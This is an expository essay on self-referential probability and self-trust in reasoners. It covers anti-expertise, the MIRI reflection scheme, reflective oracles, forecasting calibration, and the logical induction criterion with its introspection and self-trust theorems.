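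Egan and Elga argue that it is never rational to count oneself an anti-expert in one's considered opinions. Suppose you have credence c that a box contains a coin, and you know that this is your credence. If c is at least 1/2, you lean towards there being a coin, and your credence that you are wrong is 1 − c, which is at most 1/2. If c is below 1/2, you lean towards there being no coin, and your credence that you are wrong is c. So if you are coherent and know your own credences, you can never be more than 50% confident that the side you lean towards is wrong.

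This is good advice for the driver. Evidence that her considered opinions are wrong is a reason to change them, and the new ones may be right. The advice does not help with the box, because the machine responds to the new opinion as well. You have conclusive evidence that you are on the wrong side, yet you can't give that claim a probability above 1/2. If there must be some rational opinion in every situation, at least one of the three assumptions must be given up.

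### The case for incoherent credences

Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) concludes, on grounds of accuracy, that credences should sometimes violate the laws of probability. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one). The table applies it to a reasoner's credences in Q and its negation.

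| Credence in Q | Credence in not-Q | Is Q true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 |

The laws of probability require the two credences to add up to 1, and the best pair that obeys them is 0.5 and 0.5, with a penalty of 0.5. A reasoner with credence 0.5 in Q and 1 in not-Q breaks the laws but has the lowest penalty of any pair. Its credence in Q is just high enough to make Q false, so its certainty in not-Q is correct.

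Defenders of coherence can reply that this is the wrong way to use accuracy. The usual accuracy arguments hold the facts fixed and ask which credences fit them best. Caie's comparison lets the credence change the fact, so it evaluates a credence the way one evaluates an action. If someone offered to make a hundred of your other beliefs true if you believed 2 + 2 = 5, accepting might raise your overall accuracy, but it would have nothing to do with your evidence about 2 + 2. The recommended state is also odd, because the reasoner is certain that Q is false but still gives it 0.5, and can't lower that credence without making Q true. Unless the reasoner is wrong about its own credence, it must also give different credences to Q and to "my credence in Q is below 1/2", even though it knows they are equivalent.

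Caie can answer that the fact does depend on the credence here, and that a measure of accuracy should take account of that. The two sides therefore disagree about the purpose of measuring accuracy. But a reasoner with perfect self-knowledge still has no coherent credence to adopt in this case, so anyone who wants to keep the laws of probability has to give up something else.

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which the liar sentence is neither true nor false. In the probabilistic version, some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a definite one, and for certain sentences that range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore also argues that principles about probability should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. The principle that a reasoner knows its own credences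 is inconsistent in its naive form but consistent when expressed with a truth predicate.

This approach may leave a lot without a definite value. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász make the same complaint about theories that leave some sentences neither true nor false, in a passage reproduced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Such a theory contains no test for whether a sentence is undefined and doesn't limit how many are. For someone interested in self-reference, many useful properties become undefined along with the paradoxes. The four wanted every sentence to have a definite probability, and looked for a way to achieve this with the least loss of self-knowledge.

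### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

Christiano brought the idea to a MIRI workshop. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the group spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work, and found a working version a day after the workshop was due to end.

The credence function P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that also contains a symbol for P. A model of the language is a complete description of how things might be, in which every sentence is true or false. P is coherent in the strong sense that all the models can be weighted so that P(φ) is the total weight of those in which φ is true. P also gives probability 1 to every theorem of a chosen background theory, such as standard set theory.

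*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the draft, explains how to turn such a P into a random theory. The procedure goes through all sentences in some order, skipping any that the theory already proves or refutes. For each remaining sentence, it randomly adds either the sentence or its negation, using their probabilities under P, conditional on what the theory already contains. The final theory decides every sentence and contains φ with probability exactly P(φ).

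Perfect self-knowledge would mean that a < P(φ) < b holds exactly if P is certain that it holds, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. That is impossible, as Q shows. The 2013 scheme keeps only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner's credence in φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. For example, if its credence in a sentence is exactly 0.7, it is certain that this credence is above 0.69999 and below 0.70001. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7, because no open interval contains only 0.7. The scheme also implies a weak converse. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to its credence in φ lying between a and b, inclusive, then the credence does lie there.

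This is enough to give Q a value:

1. If P(Q) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that P(Q) is below 1/2. That is equivalent to Q, so P(Q) would be 1.
2. If P(Q) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that P(Q) is above 1/2, so P(Q) would be 0.
3. So P(Q) = 1/2.

With perfect self-knowledge, 1/2 would fail as well, since the reasoner would see that its credence is not below 1/2 and reject Q. Under the 2013 scheme, the reasoner knows only that its credence is within any margin of 1/2, however small. It gives probability 1/2 to its credence being slightly below 1/2, and probability 1/2 to its being 1/2 or slightly more, which agrees with its credence in Q. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner assigns this sentence 30%, because it gives a 30% chance to its credence being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance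 to its being slightly over.

The sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1" shows a drawback of the imprecision. Call it G. If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) = 1, and the reasoner is certain of a falsehood, that its credence in G is below 1. For each fraction below 1, such as 0.999999, it is also certain that this credence is higher. In the models to which the reasoner gives weight, the value of P(G) is therefore below 1 by an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

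A reasoner that is wrong about its own credence by only an infinitesimal amount can still badly misjudge a bet. It would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if its credence in G is below 1, and it would lose the money because its credence is in fact 1. Someone who knew P could sell it such tickets repeatedly.

One reader of the announcement compared the one-directional arrow with "glut" theories of truth, which count too many sentences as true, and doubted that the scheme had any force. The discussion showed that the reasoner accepts slightly too many statements with "<" and slightly too few with "≤", and that the two errors correspond. One of the draft's authors added that programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers anyway. Another reader found that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because it applied the scheme only to sentences without the symbol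 P, for which a function with only the values 0 and 1 would suffice. The proof already covered the full language, so the authors only had to correct the theorem's statement.

### Why such credences exist

The existence proof looks for a credence function that can accept a true description of itself. It has four steps:

1. Take the set A of all coherent credence functions that are certain of the background theory. This set isn't empty, and if two functions belong to it, so does any weighted average of them.
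2. For a function P in A, write down every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". This list describes P as precisely as fractions allow.
3. Let f(P) be the set of all functions in A that are certain of everything on P's list. There is always at least one, because one can interpret the symbol P as P itself. But that function need not be P.
4. Look for a P that belongs to f(P). Such a P is certain of everything on its own list, which is what the scheme demands.

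The P in step 4 comes from Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash had used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem requires f to satisfy a condition on limits. Suppose the functions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and the functions P′₁, P′₂, P′₃ and so on approach P′. If each P′ₙ is certain of Pₙ's list, then P′ must be certain of P's list.

This works because the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then P₁(φ), P₂(φ) and so on eventually lie between a and b too. The statement "a < P(φ) < b" therefore appears on their lists from some point on, and the limit P′ also assigns it probability 1. An exact statement such as "P(φ) = 1/2" can be true of P but false of every Pₙ, however close Pₙ is to P, and then P′ need not assign it probability 1. The 2013 scheme gives up exactly the statements that would prevent the theorem from applying.

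The theorem shows that a suitable P exists, but not how to find one. No program could compute such a P, since it is certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, say that a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can only approximate a coherent credence function. They give the example of using assignments of truth values that look consistent so far and dropping each one when it leads to a contradiction.

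Although each instance of the scheme is true of P, P can't give probability 1 to the general statement that all the instances are true, because a contradiction would follow. The reasoner therefore knows its credences almost exactly but can't be certain that it always does. Similarly, a sound theory cannot prove its own soundness. When the draft appeared, nobody knew of a weaker scheme that keeps the interesting part and can consistently be given probability 1 in its general form.

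Philosophers separately debate whether the Reflection principle holds for reasoners who are unsure of their own credences. The principle says that a coherent agent's credences must match its estimates of its future credences. Its defenders argue that an agent who violates it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Critics object that this argument assumes the agent is certain what its credences are. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) find that the dispute depends on whether agents without this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences. The betting argument requires predicting which bets the agent will take, and an agent that is unsure of its credences may or may not bet according to them.

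### Procrastination with probabilities

Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that solving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version of the scheme and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, describes it as unsettled whether the scheme overcomes the obstacle.

By then, Fallenstein had shown a different failure in the working paper "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic" (2014). Agents who trust each other in this way can put off a task forever, like the proof-based agents who each leave it to the next to press a button. An argument adapted from *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows how.

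Suppose that the daily agents all share the credence function P. Let Bₙ be the sentence "somebody presses the button on day n or later". The agent on day n presses the button exactly if its credence in Bₙ₊₁ is below 1. If some Bₙ had credence below 1, then Bₙ₊₁ would too, because Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ. By the scheme, the agents would be certain that Bₙ₊₁ has credence below 1, and therefore certain that the agent on day n presses the button. But then they would be certain of Bₙ, which contradicts the assumption. So every Bₙ has credence 1, and nobody presses the button.

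The agents make the same mistake as the reasoner that is certain of G. They are certain that someone will press, but an agent presses only if its credence is below 1. All the credences are exactly 1, yet P assigns probability 1 to a press because it allows for one of them to be infinitesimally below 1. Proof-based agents fail in a closely related way. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any infinite series of theories in which each proves the next one sound. These theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In such a model, someone can press the button on day N, but N can be one of the extra numbers, in which case the day never arrives.

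Fallenstein suggested restricting goals so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference to how good the outcome is. A button pressed on day one million would then be worth almost nothing, and an agent could not justify indefinite delay. The restriction excludes some goals that people seem to have. The discussion of the oracle version raises the question of whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who thinks it could not has a goal that the restriction rules out.

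Soares and Fallenstein used results of this kind to defend the study of formal logic. They accepted that practical agents will have to reason under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows), but held that many Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. The evidence supports this for the systems they had in mind, whose agents are all certain of every theorem and share one credence function. It is weaker for reasoners that are never fully certain of anything. For example, if an agent presses the button whenever its credence in a later press is below 1, and its credence never reaches 1, it will press on the first day.

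### Oracles that answer at random

The 2013 reasoner assigns fixed probabilities and is slightly uncertain about what they are. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano (2015) moved the uncertainty into the world with a reflective oracle, a device that can flip a coin to choose its answer. The oracle answers questions about probabilistic programs, which may use random bits and consult the same oracle while they run.

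A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input, a possible output α and a fraction p. It asks whether the probability that T outputs α on that input is above p. The oracle must meet these conditions:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any bias.

If a program does not always halt, its output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle then divides the missing probability among the possible outputs and answers as if the program always halted. It must use the same division for all its answers about the same program and input.

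In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) repeat the 2015 example of a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program, T, outputs either α or β. It can obtain its own code by a construction similar to the diagonal lemma, and it queries the oracle on whether T will output α with a probability above 1/2. T outputs β if the answer is yes and α if the answer is no.

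Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then T outputs α with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so r would be 1 and T would never output α. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so T would always output α. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − r is exactly 1/2. For this program, every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes half the time and no half the time, which makes T equally likely to output α or β.

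If T asks about 30% instead of 1/2, the same calculation shows that the oracle answers yes 70% of the time and T outputs α 30% of the time. These figures also appear in Yudkowsky's 30% sentence, but in the logic they described the reasoner's opinion about its own credence, whereas here they are frequencies that an observer could count.

A program can use the oracle to estimate any output probability to any desired precision. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. If a threshold equals the exact probability, the answer is random, but the estimate still converges to the right value. Because a program doesn't have to run the program it is predicting, two programs can predict each other without starting an endless chain of simulations.

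No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired precision, the probability r that the oracle answers yes to any given question. Then another program could compute r for the question about itself, precisely enough to establish either that r is above 1/3 or that it is below 2/3. If it establishes that r is above 1/3, it always outputs β, so the correct answer is no and r should have been 0. If it establishes that r is below 2/3, it always outputs α, so r should have been 1. This program makes the oracle wrong because it computes r itself, whereas T only receives the oracle's answer.

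Like the proof for the 2013 scheme, the original existence proof used a fixed-point argument and gave no method for finding an oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep printing guesses for each of the oracle's probabilities, and the guesses converge to the right value. The output never shows how close the current guess is, so a user can't know when to stop. This guarantee is weaker than computability, but it is an advance on a bare existence proof. Wyeth and colleagues extend the 2016 result to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs.

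### Players who predict each other

The most developed use of reflective oracles is in game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. A predictable player loses, and each player's best choice depends on what the other expects. Wyeth and colleagues compare the game to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds the poison by guessing what his opponent thinks he thinks.

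A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use and updates these probabilities during the game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives the other's actual strategy a nonzero probability. A suitable large class of strategies is hard to find, because it must also contain the best responses to uncertainty about that class. The computable strategies don't meet this requirement, since a best response to uncertainty about all of them is not in general computable. The class of all strategies is too large for a useful set of starting probabilities. Researchers had found only small classes that worked, along with several impossibility results.

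Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best responses, because a program with the oracle can estimate the probabilities it needs, including those about other programs with the oracle. If players start with beliefs over this class and play a known game repeatedly, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. They may end up randomizing, as matching pennies requires, although Bayesian reasoning gives them no reason to.

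If the players don't know what game they are in, the result holds for players who use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random, with chances proportional to how probable the player considers each one, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein concentrated on this case in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and their newer paper supplies one.

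Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to a single agent that predicts itself. In standard theories of rational choice, an agent plans its future actions, so it needs no beliefs about them. They construct an agent that, instead of planning, relies on beliefs about its own policy (the rule by which it acts), and these beliefs are consistent with what it does. Without the oracle, a diagonal argument normally rules out such self-prediction, because a program could consult its prediction and do the opposite.

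All of this treats the oracle as a tool for proving theorems. The agents share one oracle, which selects one fixed point when several are possible. Two people who build agents independently would have to approximate the same oracle for the results to apply. The choice of oracle hardly matters in matching pennies, which has only one equilibrium. Many games have more than one, and the choice can then determine which equilibrium the players expect.

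### Forecasts that change the outcome

Ordinary forecasts can also affect what they predict, usually without any paradox. Suppose a traffic service announces the probability of a jam on a bridge, and some drivers stay at home when the figure is high. The true probability is 90% if the service announces 0%, and it falls steadily to 40% if the service announces 100%. An announcement of 60% is correct, because drivers react to it in a way that makes the true probability 60%. A correct figure always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the announced one. On a graph of the true probability against the announced one, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the line on which the two are equal.

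Q is difficult because its true probability jumps. If the weather behaved like Q, it would rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The true probability of rain would be 100% for every forecast below 50% and 0% for every other forecast, so the graph would jump over the line where the two are equal without touching it.

Statisticians met this case when they studied calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In his comment on the paper, Philip Dawid gave the weather just described as a simple example. It rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, so each probability the forecaster uses differs from the actual frequency of rain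 by at least 50 percentage points.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in "Asymptotic Calibration" (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes her forecasts can become calibrated in the long run, to within any margin she chooses, however the weather behaves. The weather may depend on her method and her past forecasts, but not on the current day's random choice.

A simpler method that Foster published later shows how this is possible. The forecaster announces only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%. For each figure, she records how many more rainy days there have been than the figure implied, on the days she announced it. The record for 0% can't be negative, and the record for 100% can't be positive. If any record is zero, she announces that figure. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring figures where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little.

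Suppose these are 40%, with 6 rainy days too many, and 50%, with 3 too few. She announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the figure with the larger error comes up less often. Rain would make the record for 40% worse and the record for 50% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether it rains or not. The remainder comes from the 10-point gap between the figures, and she can make it as small as she likes by using a finer list. The weather can't push the errors in one direction, so over time they become small compared with the number of days.

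The random choice fills in the jump in the graph. No single forecast near 50% is right, but a mixture of forecasts just below and just above 50% can match weather that is wet half the time. The reflective oracle handles the defiant program in the same way. Both methods work only if the opponent doesn't know the outcome of the coin flip. If the forecaster publishes today's figure in the morning and the weather reacts to it in the afternoon, Dawid's example still works, and randomizing cannot make her calibrated.

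Calibration is also a weak standard. Foster's forecaster uses only her own past errors, with no data on clouds or air pressure. If it rains exactly every second day, she can stay calibrated by always forecasting a chance of rain near 50%, although anyone who watched the weather for a week could predict each day perfectly. A reasoner deciding whether to trust its own later verdicts therefore needs a stronger test than whether its stated probabilities match the frequencies.

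## Logical induction: learning to trust one's later beliefs

One stronger test is to let other people bet against the forecaster. Suppose it rains every second day and she announces 50% each morning. Anyone who buys a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and buys only on the wet days, gains 50 cents each time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a standard for reasoning about mathematics. They call a reasoner a logical inductor if no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money by betting against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. They also gave an algorithm that meets the standard.

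Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A conclusion can't be less probable than its premise, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. The 2013 scheme has this feature too, which is why no program can carry it out. A logical inductor starts with rough and even contradictory probabilities and improves them by calculating.

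### Theorems, prices and traders

A slow process supplies the theorems. By day n it has produced a finite list Dₙ, which contains all the earlier lists. In the standard example, Dₙ consists of the theorems of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ. If the price is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell a share of φ for 75 cents, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

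A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices through day n. The program must produce the strategy in time polynomial in n, for example n³ steps, so it can run longer on later days.

Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so the value of a trader's shares may never be settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. These are the plausible worlds on day n, and in each of them the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value.

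A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given source of theorems, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings, across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody proves. If "A or B" is a theorem and the prices of A and B are 0.2 and 0.3, then one share of each costs 50 cents in total and the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

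The criterion requires prices to become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves each single case, but the runs get longer very quickly as the input grows. If the price of "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 0.99 on day n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish and collect the dollar. The price on day n must therefore approach 1, even if the run that confirms the sentence takes another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, similar reasoning gives a price near 0.1 for "the nth digit of π is a 7".

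### Why trades must vary continuously

The prices on day n have to withstand traders who react to those same prices. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5", and suppose a trader buys one share of χ at any price below 0.5 and sells one share at any other price. If the price is below 0.5, χ is true, so the trader pays less than 50 cents for a share worth $1. Otherwise χ is false, and the trader receives at least 50 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader therefore profits whatever price the reasoner sets.

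Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring the number of shares a trader buys or sells to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader that buys χ at 0.49 and sells it at 0.51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. The diagonal argument needs a trader whose behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5, as the weather did when the forecast reached 50%.

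This restriction does exclude some traders that would expose the flaw, since a trader with perfectly precise access to the price would beat any logical inductor. But the restriction is mild, because a trader's response may be as steep as its program can specify. It may buy a full share at 0.4999 and sell one at 0.5001, but it can't respond to arbitrarily small differences in price as if they were large.

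### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. It does so by merging them into one:

1. It lists all efficient traders, by going through every program together with every polynomial time limit.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than the budget in any plausible world. A trader that has lost its budget has to stop.
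3. It adds up the trades of more and more of these traders each day, giving less weight to those further down the list. The result is a single large trader, the "trading firm". Since the budgets and weights limit its total losses, the losses of bad traders can't hide the unlimited gains of a good one. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm would exploit them as well.
4. It chooses prices from which the firm can gain almost nothing.

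The last step uses a fixed point. Given any set of prices, an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The adjusted prices vary continuously with the original ones because the firm's trades do, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

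The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain then stays below $1, which means that it does not exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does either.

Theorems affect the prices only through the traders' budgets. If a trader has sold shares of a sentence that is later proved, it owes $1 for each share. A trader that keeps selling such shares runs out of money, while the traders that bought them can keep trading. The prices come to reflect the strategies of the traders that have predicted well.

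### The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.6"

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Sₙ that is provably equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 0.6".

If the price is 0.55, Sₙ is true. A trader that buys a share pays 55 cents, and the share is worth $1 in every plausible world once the theory proves what the price was. Buying is profitable, which pushes the price up. If the price is 0.65, Sₙ is false. A trader that sells a share receives 65 cents for something worthless, which pushes the price down.

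A simple trader that does both buys 10 × (0.6 − price) shares, so it buys half a share at 0.55, sells half a share at 0.65, and does not trade at 0.6. This trader never loses. If the price of Sₙ were 0.59 or lower on infinitely many days, it could gain at least 4 cents on each such day. By waiting for each payment before betting again, it would keep its risk small while its winnings grew without limit. The same argument applies to prices of 0.61 or higher and to any margin, however narrow, so the price of Sₙ converges to 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1.

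At a price of exactly 0.6, Sₙ is false, so a trader that could sell only at that price would profit on every sale. But a trader's strategy must be continuous, so one that sells at 0.6 must also sell at prices slightly below, where Sₙ is true and each sale loses about 40 cents. The price can therefore be a tiny amount below 0.6 on some days, and at or above 0.6 on others, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. The share of days on which Sₙ is true keeps returning to values near 60%. If it stayed at 70%, a trader could buy every day and gain about 10 cents a day on average.

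Unlike the reflective oracle and the randomizing forecaster, a logical inductor uses no randomness. This doesn't contradict Oakes's theorem about deterministic forecasters, because the inductor passes only the calibration tests that change gradually with the price. It fails tests with a sharp cutoff. If one sorts the days by whether the price was below 0.6, Sₙ is true on all the days in one group and on none in the other, which is as badly calibrated as Dawid's weather forecaster. Requiring only the gradual tests weakens calibration, but it makes a solution without randomness possible.

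### Beliefs about today's prices

Since the algorithm is a program, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. The introspection theorem states how accurately a logical inductor prices such descriptions. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can write down, let a and b be probabilities, and let δₙ be a margin that shrinks to 0 and is also efficient to compute. Then there is an error εₙ that shrinks to 0 such that, for every n:

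- If a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is at or below a − δₙ, or at or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.8 and the current margin is 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.7, the inductor is almost certain that the price lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the price is 0.5, the inductor is almost certain that it doesn't. If the price is 0.605, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the price is within 0.01 of 0.6.

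Logical induction offers near-certainty in both directions, whereas the 2013 scheme offered certainty in one, and it needs only computable prices. The guarantee does not hold close to the boundary, and the prices of the paradoxical sentences converge to exactly that boundary.

### Beliefs about later prices

A reasoner can also have expectations about its later prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expected value Eₙ(X) on day n is the average of its prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. A first result about such days is

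Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)"),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. Today's price already equals the price that the inductor expects to set later.

The reason is that a trader could otherwise profit by arbitrage. Suppose a share costs 40 cents today, while the inductor expects its price on day f(n) to be 70 cents. A trader can buy the share for 40 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays the share's price on day f(n). On that day the trader sells the share, uses the proceeds to settle the contract, and keeps 30 cents whatever the price is. The trader has to recognize day f(n) when it comes, so the theorem requires f(n) to be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

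A reasoner's expected later credence can equal its current credence even if it doesn't trust its later self. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of a reasoner with credence 0.5 in φ that expects to find out the truth and then react insanely. It is sure that its later credence will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is therefore 0.5, as the formula requires, but it is sure that its later self will be wrong either way.

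Trust would mean that high confidence later counts as a reason for high confidence now. A natural formula for this is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

This principle is a probabilistic relative of the soundness schema, with "I will be more than p confident" in place of "it is provable". But it fails for a sentence equivalent to "my later credence in this sentence is below p". Given that the later credence is above p, the sentence is false, so the right credence now is 0. The present self does better than the later one here because it conditions on exact information about the later credence.

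The self-trust theorem therefore softens the threshold. Instead of asking whether the later price exceeds p, it uses a weight w, which is 0 for later prices up to p, rises steadily over a short interval of length δₙ, and is 1 from there on. With p = 0.95 and δₙ = 0.01, a later price of 0.95 has weight 0, a later price of 0.955 has weight 1/2, and a later price of 0.96 or more has weight 1. Write [φₙ] for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is

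Eₙ("[φₙ] · w") ≳ p · Eₙ("w"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Suppose the inductor assigns a 10% chance to its later price for φₙ being clearly above 0.95, and otherwise expects a price clearly below 0.95. Then Eₙ("w") is 0.1, so the inductor must assign a probability of at least about 9.5% to φₙ being true *and* the later price being high. Dividing by 10% gives a probability of at least about 95% for φₙ, conditional on the later price being high. The inductor's overall credence in φₙ today might be only 12%, but if it learned that it would later be more than 95% confident, it should now be at least about 95% confident too, even without knowing what will convince it.

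A logical inductor is not entitled to conclude that φₙ is true. It also may not apply the rule when someone tells it the exact later price of a paradoxical sentence. For example, if it learns that its later price for "my later price is below 0.6" will be exactly 0.6, it assigns that sentence a credence near 0, but if it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 0.6, it assigns roughly 0.6.

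### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for rational people in 1984. His reflection principle requires that

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, if you suppose that tomorrow you will have credence r in A, your credence in A given that supposition should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the version that Zollman and Dorst examine, in which your current credence should equal your estimate of your future credence. This version corresponds to the first result about the inductor's later prices. Van Fraassen defended his principle by arguing that violating it exposes you to guaranteed betting losses.

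Self-reference is a problem for the principle in its exact form. Let A be "my later credence in A is below 0.6". Supposing that the later credence is exactly r settles whether A is true, so the present reasoner's credence in A under that supposition should be 1 if r is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise, but the principle requires it to be r. The self-trust theorem avoids this by giving the present reasoner only blurred information about the later credence.

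Critics of the principle have mostly used more ordinary cases. You remember what you ate last night, but in a year you will have forgotten, and your lower credence then is no reason to doubt your memory now. Similarly, a drug may be about to make you confident that you can fly, but that is no reason to believe it now. A logical inductor never faces such cases, because the theorem is about the prices that the same algorithm will compute on day f(n), with all earlier theorems still available. If someone edits the program or a memory chip fails, the machine's later output is no longer P_f(n), and the theorem gives no reason to trust it. Van Fraassen demanded reflection of rational people whatever might happen to them, whereas a logical inductor satisfies it because of how its algorithm works, and only while the machine runs that algorithm.

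### Beliefs about the consistency of one's own theory

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor whose theorems come from Peano Arithmetic has a price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" that converges to 1 as n grows. Each of these sentences is a theorem, because one could check all the proofs up to that length, and each can be written down quickly. The price therefore rises long before anyone could finish the check.

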